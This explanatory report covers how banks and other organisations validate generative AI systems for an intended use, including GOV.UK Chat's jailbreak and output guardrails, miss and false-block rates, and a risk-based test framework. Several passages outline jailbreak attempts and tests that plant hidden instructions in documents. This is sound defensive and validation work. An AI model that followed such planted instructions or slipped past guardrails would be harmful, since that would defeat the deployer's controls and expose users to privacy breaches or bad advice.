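# Validating generative AI for an intended use with prompts, filters and restrictions

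## What model validation asks, and why general-purpose models strain it

Model validation is an independent assessment of whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and where it fails. The intended use is the stated task, users, inputs, outputs and consequences for which an organisation approves the model. Much of the writing on validation practice comes from banking, where a wrong or misused model can directly cause a loss. US regulators have published validation guidance for banks since at least 2000.

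Validators developed their methods on models that do one task. A foundation model is a general-purpose generative model, usually bought from a vendor, that can summarise, translate, write code or chat depending on what someone types into it. An organisation that wants it for one job builds a wrapper around it, which consists of the prompts, filters, document retrieval, permissions, output formats and human review that fit the model to that job. Users interact with the wrapped system, meaning the foundation model and its wrapper together. People disagree about whether such a system can be validated the way banks validate a single-task model.

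### A model with one job

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each applicant for a personal loan is to default within a year. The model takes a fixed set of inputs (income, existing debts, payment history) and returns one number, a probability. A year later the bank knows who defaulted, so a validator can check the estimates without debating what a good answer would have looked like. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average probability of 3%, about 300 of them should have defaulted. If 450 did, the model's estimates were too low for those borrowers. The validator can also sort the borrowers into bands and check that those rated at 10% defaulted more often than those rated at 1%.

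The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US banking regulators in April 2026, divides this work into three components.

Conceptual soundness concerns a model's design, meaning the modelling choices, assumptions, data and developmental testing behind it. For the loan-default model, a validator would ask why the developers chose these inputs, and whether data on loans made during a boom can help predict defaults in a recession.

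Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example, 300 expected defaults with 450 actual ones. In back-testing, a common form, the validator makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

Ongoing monitoring tracks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. A model that predicts loan defaults using data on salaried borrowers may become inaccurate once the bank starts lending to students.

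All three components descend from the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which the 2026 document replaced.

They all involve "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. The experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the organisation to make someone act. Developers who check their own work are not independent enough, and an outside analyst lacks standing if they find a serious error but cannot delay the launch.

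The 2026 guidance covers methods that turn input data into "quantitative estimates", and the regulators left generative AI outside its scope. The three components are still the usual starting point. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2025), applies each of them to generative models, and nearly every step is harder than it was for the default model.

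### What a generative model changes

General-purpose models are hard to validate partly because they can be used for so many tasks. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Breeden, 2025) contrasts earlier machine-learning models, each optimised for one problem, with language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text across the broadest possible range of contexts. A loan-default model takes some effort to misuse because it accepts only loan data and returns only a probability, whereas a user can misuse a foundation model just by typing a different question. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list this as "usage risk". The Federal Reserve's point that even an accurate model carries high risk when misapplied therefore matters much more for foundation models.

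A generative model's output is also hard to check, because two good summaries of the same complaint call may not share a sentence and no later event will show which was right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore split quality into several measures. They check whether a summary is complete, fluent and free of misrepresented facts. For an answer based on retrieved documents, they check how many of its statements the documents support, whether it addresses the question, and whether the search found the right documents. Human graders can score all this but quickly become too expensive, so validators turn to automatic scoring, often by another language model. That scorer also makes mistakes, so outcomes analysis now has to include comparing its scores with human judgments to learn how large its errors are.

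A model can also give different answers to the same question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely candidate, so identical requests should give identical answers, but often they don't. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models on three financial tasks, sixteen times per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave exactly the same output every time, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, had 12.5% consistency, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 36%. *LLM Output Drift* concludes that consistency falls as models grow, but five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences between them. The paper's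 main measure is also strict, since it counts two outputs as different if a single character changes.

Khatchadourian and Franco cite work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which traced much of the variation to a cause outside the model. Servers process requests in batches, and small numerical differences arise as the batch size changes. In the company's test, 1,000 identical runs of one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, temperature zero greatly reduces variance but does not make a model fully deterministic, and some reasoning models do not accept the setting.

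Customers may not mind much if a model's wording changes between runs, but they will care if the substance does. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by having frontier models analyse the same body of customer feedback repeatedly. It measured "theme churn", which is zero when the same themes come back each time and rises as fewer of them match. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent of the eligible models when used without further controls, with a churn of 0.616, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.706. In a separate test of scale, Fable's churn rose from 0.552 with 100 customer records to 0.726 with 5,000. A manager who ran that analysis twice could get substantially different lists of customer complaints. Validators therefore have to repeat each test, because a single good answer is only one of a range the model could give.

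Vendors' limited disclosure hinders the review of conceptual soundness more than any other part of validation. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but holds that the principles of model risk management still apply. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may have come from the researchers revising the indicators and adding companies between editions. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing resources and what happens after release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so a bank cannot tell how much of a vendor's high score comes from questions the model had already seen in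 training.

Breeden concludes from difficulties like these that continuous monitoring must replace pre-launch validation as the main control. Part of the argument is that generative models keep learning from new data, but this is not true of every deployment. An organisation can run a fixed, dated version of a model that does not learn from its conversations. Breeden's argument still holds where it relies on changes in what people ask the model.

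### One request through a wrapped system

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about official guidance, makes a good example because its builders have documented it unusually openly. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced its launch to users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, describes the system's parts, and gives a typical question: "How do I apply for a UTR?" (A UTR is the reference number that the tax authority gives to people who file returns.)

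The system first checks the user's question. Software looks for the usual formats of phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards, and rejects the message if it finds one. This is fast and predictable, but because the software recognises only formats, it would miss a name and medical history written in plain words and would treat a harmless 16-digit reference number as a payment card. A separate check, described in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, uses a language model to check for jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to trick the system out of its restrictions. Checks that can block an input, an output or an action are called guardrails. An input guardrail runs before there is an answer, so it can inspect only the question. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system also sorts questions by intent, so that a greeting, a request for advice and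 a factual question each get a different kind of response.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before any user message. The instructions here are to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. They apply to every conversation, but the deployer wrote them without knowing what any particular user would ask, and they cannot stop an answer that ignores them.

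Next, a second, smaller model converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search retrieves the passages of guidance whose numbers are closest to the question's. DSIT put the collection at roughly 100,000 pages, split into about 700,000 passages, which is far more text than anyone could paste into a prompt. The search ranks passages by similarity and by details such as document type, so it cannot establish that a passage answers the question. It also cannot find guidance that nobody has published.

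In the generation step, the foundation model receives the instructions, the passages and the question, and writes an answer. The model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, according to DSIT's record. Its input includes the relevant guidance, if retrieval worked, but not the user's tax file. The model also retains what it learned in training. The builders instruct it to disregard that material, but they cannot directly confirm that it does.

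The output check passes the finished answer to a language model again, with a list of rules on matters such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The model reports which rules, if any, the answer broke. The team added this check because the system prompt fell short. *Output guardrails* (2024) records that adversarial testing had exposed problems the team did not believe better prompts could fix. Unlike earlier steps, an output guardrail can examine the actual answer. But if it sees only the answer, it can catch an insult much more easily than a wrong deadline, because nothing in the text shows that the deadline is wrong.

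The last step is human review. In GOV.UK Chat the reviewer is the user, who gets links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. Banks may use a trained employee instead, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a control in which subject experts review every output before anyone bases a decision on it. A reviewer may know things the software doesn't. But the user sees only the pages that retrieval found, and someone who asked because they didn't know the answer will have trouble spotting a subtle error in it. Employees may become less reliable as errors become rarer. Breeden cites research on airport screening and industrial inspection in which people were more likely to miss faults when there were fewer of them.

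### Three ways to fail, and two rates

A wrapped system can answer requests outside its intended use. It can produce harmful or rule-breaking content, such as abuse, illegal advice or someone's personal data. It can also produce nonsense or falsehoods, including fluent claims with no basis in the supplied sources. People usually call such a claim a hallucination, though "unsupported statement" is a plainer term.

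Each of these failures can occur without the others. If a tax chatbot gives a correct recipe for lentil soup, the answer is out of scope but true and harmless. If it politely gives the wrong filing date, the answer is in scope and inoffensive, but someone may pay a penalty. If it reveals another taxpayer's real address, the answer breaches privacy even though it may be accurate. A filter built to catch one of these failures may miss the others.

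The published results for GOV.UK Chat also show why the numbers need to be kept separate. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, an 88% answer rate for in-scope questions, and 508 jailbreak attempts across two public pilots, all of which the guardrails stopped. The jailbreak figure is encouraging about harmful content, though it can include only attempts that were detected. It doesn't measure accuracy or how often the system answered ordinary off-topic questions. The word "jailbreak" can confuse this last point, because DSIT's record defines it as drawing out any output beyond the intended use, while the pilot report defines it as an attempt to get an inappropriate or harmful response.

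Two rates describe how well a guardrail does its job. The miss rate is the share of cases that it should block but lets through:

miss rate = cases wrongly let through ÷ all cases that should be blocked

If testers send 200 requests that the system should refuse and 12 get through, the miss rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly stops:

false-block rate = legitimate cases wrongly blocked ÷ all legitimate cases

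If it stops 30 of 1,000 legitimate requests, the false-block rate is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%.

The miss rate and the false-block rate need to be read together, because a guardrail that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and is useless. The share of real traffic that should be blocked also matters. If only 100 of 10,000 messages should be blocked, a guardrail with the same 6% miss rate and 3% false-block rate correctly stops 94 messages and wrongly stops 297, so about three quarters of the messages it blocks are legitimate.

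GOV.UK Chat left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, but this is not its false-block rate, because a question can also go unanswered when it is ambiguous or when retrieval finds nothing useful. Whether an organisation should worry more about blocking acceptable answers or letting inappropriate ones through depends on who is using the system. When the GOV.UK team added its output check in 2024, it singled out wrongly blocked answers as the effect to watch and accepted that some inappropriate ones would get through, because the pilot was closed to the public.

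## Choosing what to validate: the model, the application or the use

Validators have to decide what they are testing before they can measure anything, such as a miss rate. The question hardly arises for a loan-default model, which does one job inside one decision. But a bank that licenses a foundation model can validate the model itself, each application built on it, or each use of an application. It can also class the tool as a productivity aid, like a spell-checker, and not validate it at all.

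### Four answers for one bank

Suppose a bank builds 40 applications on one foundation model, and one of them summarises complaint calls. The complaints team reads the summaries to decide which department should handle each case. The compliance team uses the same summaries to count customers who allege that the bank sold them an unsuitable product, and reports the count to a regulator.

Validators who examine the foundation model can read the vendor's documentation and run their own tests through the vendor's interface. They might learn how well the model handles long documents, or whether it follows instructions in Spanish. They do this work once and all 40 applications benefit. But vendors don't disclose much of what a validator would want to know, as Wan and colleagues found, and no test at this level involves the bank's prompts, call transcripts or staff. A model that summarises news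 articles well may still leave out the one sentence in a forty-minute call where the customer mentions a bereavement.

Validators who look only at individual applications can easily miss a weakness that those applications share through their foundation model. The Federal Reserve describes assessing model risk in aggregate as sound practice, including the risk that several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. Suppose the foundation model sometimes misreads negative numbers in tables. Forty validators, each looking at one application, might each record a small, tolerable weakness, and nobody would notice that the bank's credit, treasury and fraud teams are all exposed to the same error.

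To validate the application, validators test it on real transcripts with the bank's own prompt and filters in place. The bank controls most of this evidence and can rerun the test whenever it likes. But the test can't establish how good a summary needs to be. Suppose 4% of summaries leave out a customer's secondary grievance. This hardly affects the complaints team, because the main grievance decides where the case goes. But if customers tend to mention the unsuitable product second, the compliance team's count for the regulator will be too low. A single verdict on the application would therefore be wrong for one of the teams.

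Validating each use solves that problem. The compliance team could have people listen to 500 calls and compare their count with the system's, which is ordinary outcomes analysis. But validating every use takes a lot of work. If each of the 40 applications has three uses, the bank needs 120 validations. At three weeks each, they would take 360 weeks, or about eight years of one person's time. Real banks may have many more applications. Xiao (2026), in *The do-it-all machine*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, describes pressure to manage the risks of hundreds if not thousands of new ones. Validators also can't examine a use that nobody has told them about.

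A bank that calls the tool a productivity aid still has some evidence about it, such as a security review, a vendor contract and login figures, but none of this shows whether the outputs are correct. That may be acceptable when an employee asks the tool to make their own email more polite, since they know what it should say, but it is much less acceptable when they ask about the contents of a contract they haven't read.

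### What banks do, and the case for skipping validation

Of the 13 banks that Risk.net surveyed for Xiao's feature, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validate language models by default. The other eleven, including Citi and JPMorgan, vary their approach with the level of risk. A later Risk.net opinion article, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, says most banks skipped validation for Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, and for similar applications by classing them as productivity tools. The two accounts are compatible, since a bank can validate a lending application and exempt an office assistant.

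The survey covered a small sample of thirteen banks, and "by default" describes which systems go to the validators but not what the validators do with them. The survey came out on 13 April 2026, four days before regulators replaced SR 11-7, so it describes what banks did under the old guidance.

The productivity label had some basis in SR 11-7, which defined a model by its quantitative output, since a draft email is not a quantitative estimate. But the bank applies the label to a product, and the product's output depends on what someone asks for. An analyst can ask Copilot to condense a borrower's accounts into a page for the credit file, or ask it how likely the borrower is to default. The second request will probably produce a number, from a system that nobody has tested as a default model. So a bank that relies on the label needs to know what its employees are asking.

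Asked about Copilot, the head of AI at a large global bank gave Risk.net a more fundamental objection: "You cannot validate a foundation model." In one sense this is right, because a foundation model has no intended use to test it against. But Copilot is an application, with its own interface and its own access to company files. It is hard to validate for a different reason, because employees can use it for nearly anything. A bank could still validate it for a few common tasks, such as summarising meetings and searching internal policies, though the result would cover only those tasks.

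Validators can account for a generative model's varying answers by measuring how many summaries, over repeated runs, omit something important, just as they judge the loan-default model by its rates and not by single borrowers. The opinion article also argues that SR 11-7's methods are hard to apply to generative models because these "never seem to give the same answer twice", but deciding what counts as important is harder than dealing with this variation. That difficulty would remain even if the model gave identical answers every time.

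Speed was the argument that persuaded most of the industry, because banks feared falling behind and saw validation as a roadblock. Validation does take a long time, judging by the 360 weeks, but a bank has options between full validation and none. Banks could have treated Copilot the way the Federal Reserve accepts for models its guidance does cover. If the business need is urgent, a bank may use such a model before validation is complete, but it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

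Validators can also share work between uses. If the imaginary bank's validators spent three weeks on each application and then three days on each use, they would need 192 weeks instead of 360. They would need even fewer if they left out uses where an error would do almost no harm.

### Sharma's proposal

Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, proposes that banks formally class both the generative AI system and every application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. The Risk.net opinion article describes this proposal, which Sharma made in a March 2026 paper in the *Journal of Operational Risk*. The proposal goes beyond the practice Risk.net reported at Citi, one of the eleven banks with a flexible approach.

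Classing a tool as a model is attractive mainly for administrative reasons, because someone then normally has to own the tool, document it and record its weaknesses. Sharma told Risk.net that the goal is to bring risks like hallucination and opacity into that process. A bank could get this benefit even if its tests were fairly weak.

It is harder to judge how much the tests would catch, because Sharma writes that the recommendation to validate rests on "real-time testing" but withheld the results as confidential. Sharma also concedes that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, so it is unclear what validators would conclude about the system itself, as distinct from its applications. They could record the version, the vendor's evidence and the weaknesses that every application inherits. That record would be useful, particularly for the shared faults described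 above, but it wouldn't show that the model is fit for any particular use.

Sharma accepts that validation can't be exhaustive for generative applications, and adds two controls. One is a library of approved, validated prompts. If the complaints team always uses the same prompt, validators can test it on 500 transcripts, but they can't test everything an employee might type. The transcripts still vary, though, and any follow-up question an employee types falls outside the library. The approach suits the complaint summaries well, but strictly limiting Copilot to approved prompts would remove most of the reason for having it.

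The other control is human review, which Sharma calls the most important control for risks such as hallucination. If that is right, validators should test the reviewer and the software together, because the risk from an application with a 5% error rate depends on whether reviewers catch most of the errors or hardly any.

On balance, these arguments favour validating an application for a stated use and keeping one shared file on the underlying foundation model. The AI head's objection doesn't apply to this approach, which takes far less work than starting afresh for every use.

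### What US bank regulators ask for

US regulators have not required any of this. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic AI takes actions, such as making a payment, as well as producing text.) Under the same footnote, banks are left to work out suitable controls for excluded tools through their own risk management.

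The exclusion had a limited effect because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. They also expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Banks did lose an agreed description of good practice that a validator could cite when disagreeing with the business.

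In a 2021 handbook booklet on model risk, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, advised that controls on an AI tool should match the risk of the function it supports, whether or not the bank classed the tool as a model. That advice directly countered the productivity-tool argument. The OCC rescinded the booklet in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance.

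The OCC also promised in that bulletin to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to gather views before they write rules or guidance. The OCC does not appear to have issued this one by early December 2026.

Meanwhile, supervisors had begun raising AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October three US regulators were asking banks about advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. So a bank that had skipped validation could still have to explain a system to an examiner. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't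 a license for inaction* that banks must confront these risks with or without definitive guidance.

On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and at licensed nonbank financial firms. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), it provides questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of these are far below the $30 billion mark, so the framework covers many banks that SR 26-2 was not mainly written for.

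The OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. The OCC took the misleading name from an executive order of that autumn and uses it for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework therefore applies even to a bank whose only such technology is an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

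The OCC notes that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest. It therefore fills part of the gap left in April, but it is only a resource for examiners and sets no expectations for banks. Banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder (2026) in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

The OCC favors validating the use. It suggests that banks classify risk by the consequences of failure, the amount of agency delegated and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. SR 26-2 would classify the two differently. Its definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based software, so the agent might not count as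 a model.

Banks that never validated their drafting assistants can take some reassurance from the example, because drafting has limited consequences. That reason no longer holds once an employee pastes the draft into a credit file.

The OCC framework's sections on model risk and testing are looser than a validator might hope. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that certain principles of model risk management, including validation principles, "may be instructive" for these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the potential consequences, the rate of change, the variability of outputs and its reliance on outside vendors. The range, rigour and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. This flexibility is sensible for a meeting summariser,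 but it makes the choice of who rates the use important, because a bank could let developers check their own application if it rated the use as minor.

Morrison Foerster's section on permitted use lists what a bank may write down before deployment: what the system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must step in. A validator could work from such a document.

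Opinion is still divided on whether banks need firmer rules. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

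### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

Regulators outside banking have worked with intended use for much longer. Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for a similar purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent objectively and can consider what the firm claims about the product, how it designed it and how it distributes it. A disclaimer in small print may therefore not keep the product from being treated as a medical device.

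Suppose a company builds an app on a general-purpose model and offers it to patients for checking whether a mole looks cancerous. The company is making a medical device, and the FDA will want evidence of how well the app checks moles. The vendor of the underlying model generally isn't making a medical device if it makes no medical claims and did not design the model for medicine. The company can't pass responsibility back to the vendor either, because the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software holds device makers responsible for the safe performance of the whole device, even though they don't control how the supplier develops the software. A bank that uses a vendor's model is in much the same position.

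US device law also has something like the productivity-aid category, but with conditions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions. The software must not analyse medical images, for example, and professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Banks that exempted Copilot could have set a similar condition by allowing it without validation only where employees can check the answer themselves.

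This approach does not cover uses that nobody claims. A doctor may type a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot that its vendor never offered for diagnosis, and the FDA will have seen no evidence of how well it diagnoses. Banks have the same problem when an analyst asks Copilot about a default.

The EU AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and the systems built for a particular purpose. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Validators of vendor models usually lack this information. The Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The list of high-risk purposes includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not detecting financial fraud.

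A bank can therefore take on new duties without changing any software. If it starts scoring loan applicants with a general-purpose chatbot that was not previously high-risk, the Act treats the bank as the provider of a high-risk system. The bank must then manage risks, test the system against its intended purpose, document it and arrange human oversight. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which partly covers uses that nobody claims as intended. For credit scoring, however, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body. This is less demanding than the independent challenge that bank regulators expect for ordinary models.

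These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A deal reached in May defers them to 2 December 2027, according to the compliance site *AI Risk & Governance*. The duties depend on the definition of intended purpose, which is already settled. The Act defines it as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. A provider that describes its product as "an assistant for bank staff" tells a validator very little about what to test.

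## Writing an intended use that can be tested

No test result could contradict a use statement as vague as "an assistant for bank staff". The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, advises makers of medical software to check whether their statement makes a testable claim about performance (*Crafting an intended purpose*, 2023).

The MHRA's example is software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The maker's first version describes "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes", so a tester can't tell which patients to recruit or who should operate the software. In the rewritten version, trained optometrists use it with named scanners to help identify stage 1 retinopathy in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. The software must detect at least 97% of cases and correctly clear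 at least 88% of people without the disease, which a trial can check.

The new version is also much narrower, because the maker had trained the software only on people in that group. If a maker doesn't specify the patients, the MHRA assumes the widest possible population and expects evidence for all of it. A validator can treat a chatbot the same way, and assume that an intended use statement covers every language if it doesn't mention any.

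Engineers of self-driving cars use a similar idea called the operational design domain, the set of conditions (such as road type and weather) in which a car is meant to drive itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining one for general-purpose models, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Bank examiners now have a reason to look for something similar, because "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" is the first component of the OCC framework.

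### A card-dispute assistant

Suppose a bank wants a "customer-service assistant" for people who dispute card payments, perhaps because a shop charged them twice or never sent the goods. A testable statement might look like this:

| Element | Card-dispute assistant |
|---|---|
| Users | Personal customers aged 18 or over, logged in to the bank's app |
| Permitted requests | How to dispute a payment on the customer's own card, the deadline, what evidence to send, the status of an open dispute |
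| Forbidden requests | Predictions of who will win; legal, tax or credit advice; other people's accounts; help with a false claim |
| Permitted sources | The bank's current dispute rules; the customer's own card payments and dispute records |
| Permitted actions | Read those records; open a dispute once the customer confirms the details; transfer to staff. No refunds and no closing of disputes |
| Response when refusing | Name what the assistant can help with and offer a link or a transfer. If part of the request is permitted, answer that part |
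| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Expected volume | 100,000 conversations a month, a tenth of them in Spanish |
| Consequences of errors | Out-of-scope answer: the customer acts on advice the bank never checked. Rule-breaking answer: a privacy breach or a fraud. False answer: the customer misses a deadline and loses a refund. Wrong refusal: the customer phones, or gives up |

The validator can test each line. Because the sources are fixed, graders can check a deadline against the current rules instead of debating whether it is right. The validator can check the actions in the system's logs, where a single refund is a failure. The refusal line matters because without it, one grader will pass a curt "I can't help with that" and another will fail it.

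### Requests that are on neither list

The lists of permitted and forbidden requests will never be complete, because customers can phrase a request in endless ways and combine several in one message. "My gym keeps charging me after I cancelled" is a card dispute, but "how do I cancel my gym?" isn't. "Will I get the money back before my rent is due?" combines a question about status with a request for a prediction. Some requests will therefore be on neither list. If the assistant refuses all of these, it will turn away legitimate customers, and if it answers them all, it will answer some it should have refused.

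Narrowing the subject doesn't remove the problem. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training models on a single specialist domain, but concedes that it is unclear where one method of analysing beams ends and general structural mechanics begins.

Whether an exchange is in scope can also depend on who is asking and how the system words its answer. In a February 2026 discussion recorded in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps as ordinary lifestyle advice, but thought it could be medical advice for a patient on obesity medication. They were also less concerned about "You may have this disease" than about "You have this disease".

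Numan, which has an AI health coach for people on its weight-loss programme, brought draft use statements for four versions of the coach to the workshop. The first version gave general lifestyle tips, and the last used blood tests and remembered earlier conversations. According to Numan's account in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), participants discussed whether "low iron" is information and "iron deficiency" a diagnosis, but found no precise threshold between the two. They agreed that example outputs were more useful than careful wording.

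Examples can also expose contradictions. In one example output for the fourth version, the coach recommends a gentle workout because the user had mentioned having hypertension. But Numan lists gentler exercise for remembered hypertension among that version's risks, rates the severity "very high" and proposes blocking such reasoning. The mismatch may have been deliberate, since Numan wrote the materials to provoke discussion. In a real use statement, the validator would have to ask which one the company meant.

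The bank therefore needs a default rule and a record of decisions. The card-dispute assistant could refuse any request that doesn't concern a payment on the customer's own card, and transfer to staff any request that does concern one but is on neither list. A named manager outside the development team would settle borderline requests and record each one as a test case, with the decision, the reason, the date, and examples of an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. For the rent question, an acceptable answer might give the usual waiting time and say the assistant can't promise a date. An unacceptable answer would be "yes, you'll have it by Friday".

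It also helps to have two people independently sort 200 real requests into permitted and forbidden before testing starts. If they disagree about 30 of them, the intended-use statement needs more work, because a difference of a few percentage points between two test scores might only reflect who marked the tests.

### From risks to tests

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) offers a way to turn a statement like this into a set of tests. The framework has six categories of risk, each with its own kinds of test. It draws on earlier research and on experience with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform.

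For factual errors and omissions, experts write a "golden set" of questions with the facts each answer must contain, and testers check that the system retrieves the right documents and answers only from them. For harmful or out-of-scope advice, testers send requests that the system should refuse. For privacy and security, they plant fictitious names and record numbers in the data and try to extract them, and they hide instructions in documents to see whether the system follows them. For bias, they send pairs of requests that differ only in a detail such as age or ethnicity. For instability, they rerun a fixed set of important cases when something changes. For deliberate misuse, they search for new attacks and turn the successful ones into permanent tests.

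The framework also links each risk to the part of the system most likely to cause it: the guardrails, the prompts and retrieval, or the surrounding application. If the card-dispute assistant quotes an old deadline, testers would first check whether retrieval found the current rules.

This is a useful checklist, though the bank should split Zhou's second category, since an out-of-scope answer may be harmless. There is little evidence that the framework works. Zhou gives examples of failures in the clinical assistant but does not say how many faults the tests caught, and acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations or uses. The framework also sets no metrics or thresholds, so a team could run every test and still not know whether a 3% error rate is acceptable.

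### Deriving limits from consequences

A bank can work out an acceptable error rate from the harm it would cause:

expected harmful events = volume × error rate × share of errors that cause harm

Here, volume means the number of conversations in which that kind of error could occur. If the bank decides how many harmful events it can tolerate, it can turn the formula round:

highest acceptable error rate = tolerable harmful events ÷ (volume × share of errors that cause harm)

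Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 monthly conversations are in scope, 9,000 contain an out-of-scope request that breaks no rules, and 1,000 contain a harmful or rule-breaking request, such as one for another person's payment history. These figures and the others below are invented.

| Failure | Monthly volume | Share of errors that cause harm | Tolerable harmful events a month | Highest acceptable error rate |
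|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope answer | 9,000 | 1% | 9 | 10% |
| Harmful or rule-breaking answer | 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 0.2% |
| False or unsupported answer | 90,000 | 5% | 45 | 1% |

The tolerable number of events needs a reason. For false answers, the bank estimates that each harmful one costs $200 to put right and sets aside $9,000 a month, which pays for 45. For out-of-scope answers, its staff can trace and correct about two harmful cases a week, or roughly nine a month. No test can establish a rate of zero for privacy breaches or frauds, so although the bank wants none, it chooses one a month as the point beyond which it would switch the assistant off. A leak counts towards this limit even if nobody asked for anything improper.

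The first two limits are miss rates, so the bank also needs a limit on false blocks. If its phone lines can take 1,800 extra calls a month, and every customer the assistant wrongly refuses makes one call, the highest acceptable false-block rate is 1,800 ÷ 90,000, or 2%.

The share of false answers that cause harm is usually the least certain figure. If 10% of false answers cause harm instead of 5%, the limit for false answers halves to 0.5%. The bank can improve its estimate by checking what happened to a sample of customers who received false answers.

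NHS England, which tested an AI tool for summarising patients' records, reported in the MHRA case studies that it could track how often errors occurred but not their clinical impact, because it hadn't tested severity. It cited an earlier study of AI-written clinical notes that had graded errors by severity. In that study, 1.47% of sentences contained fabrications and 44% of these were major, so about 0.65% of sentences contained a major fabrication. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%, but only 16.7% of omissions were major, giving a major omission rate of about 0.58%. Counting errors without grading them would have made omissions look more than twice as big a problem as fabrications, even though the rates of major errors were similar.

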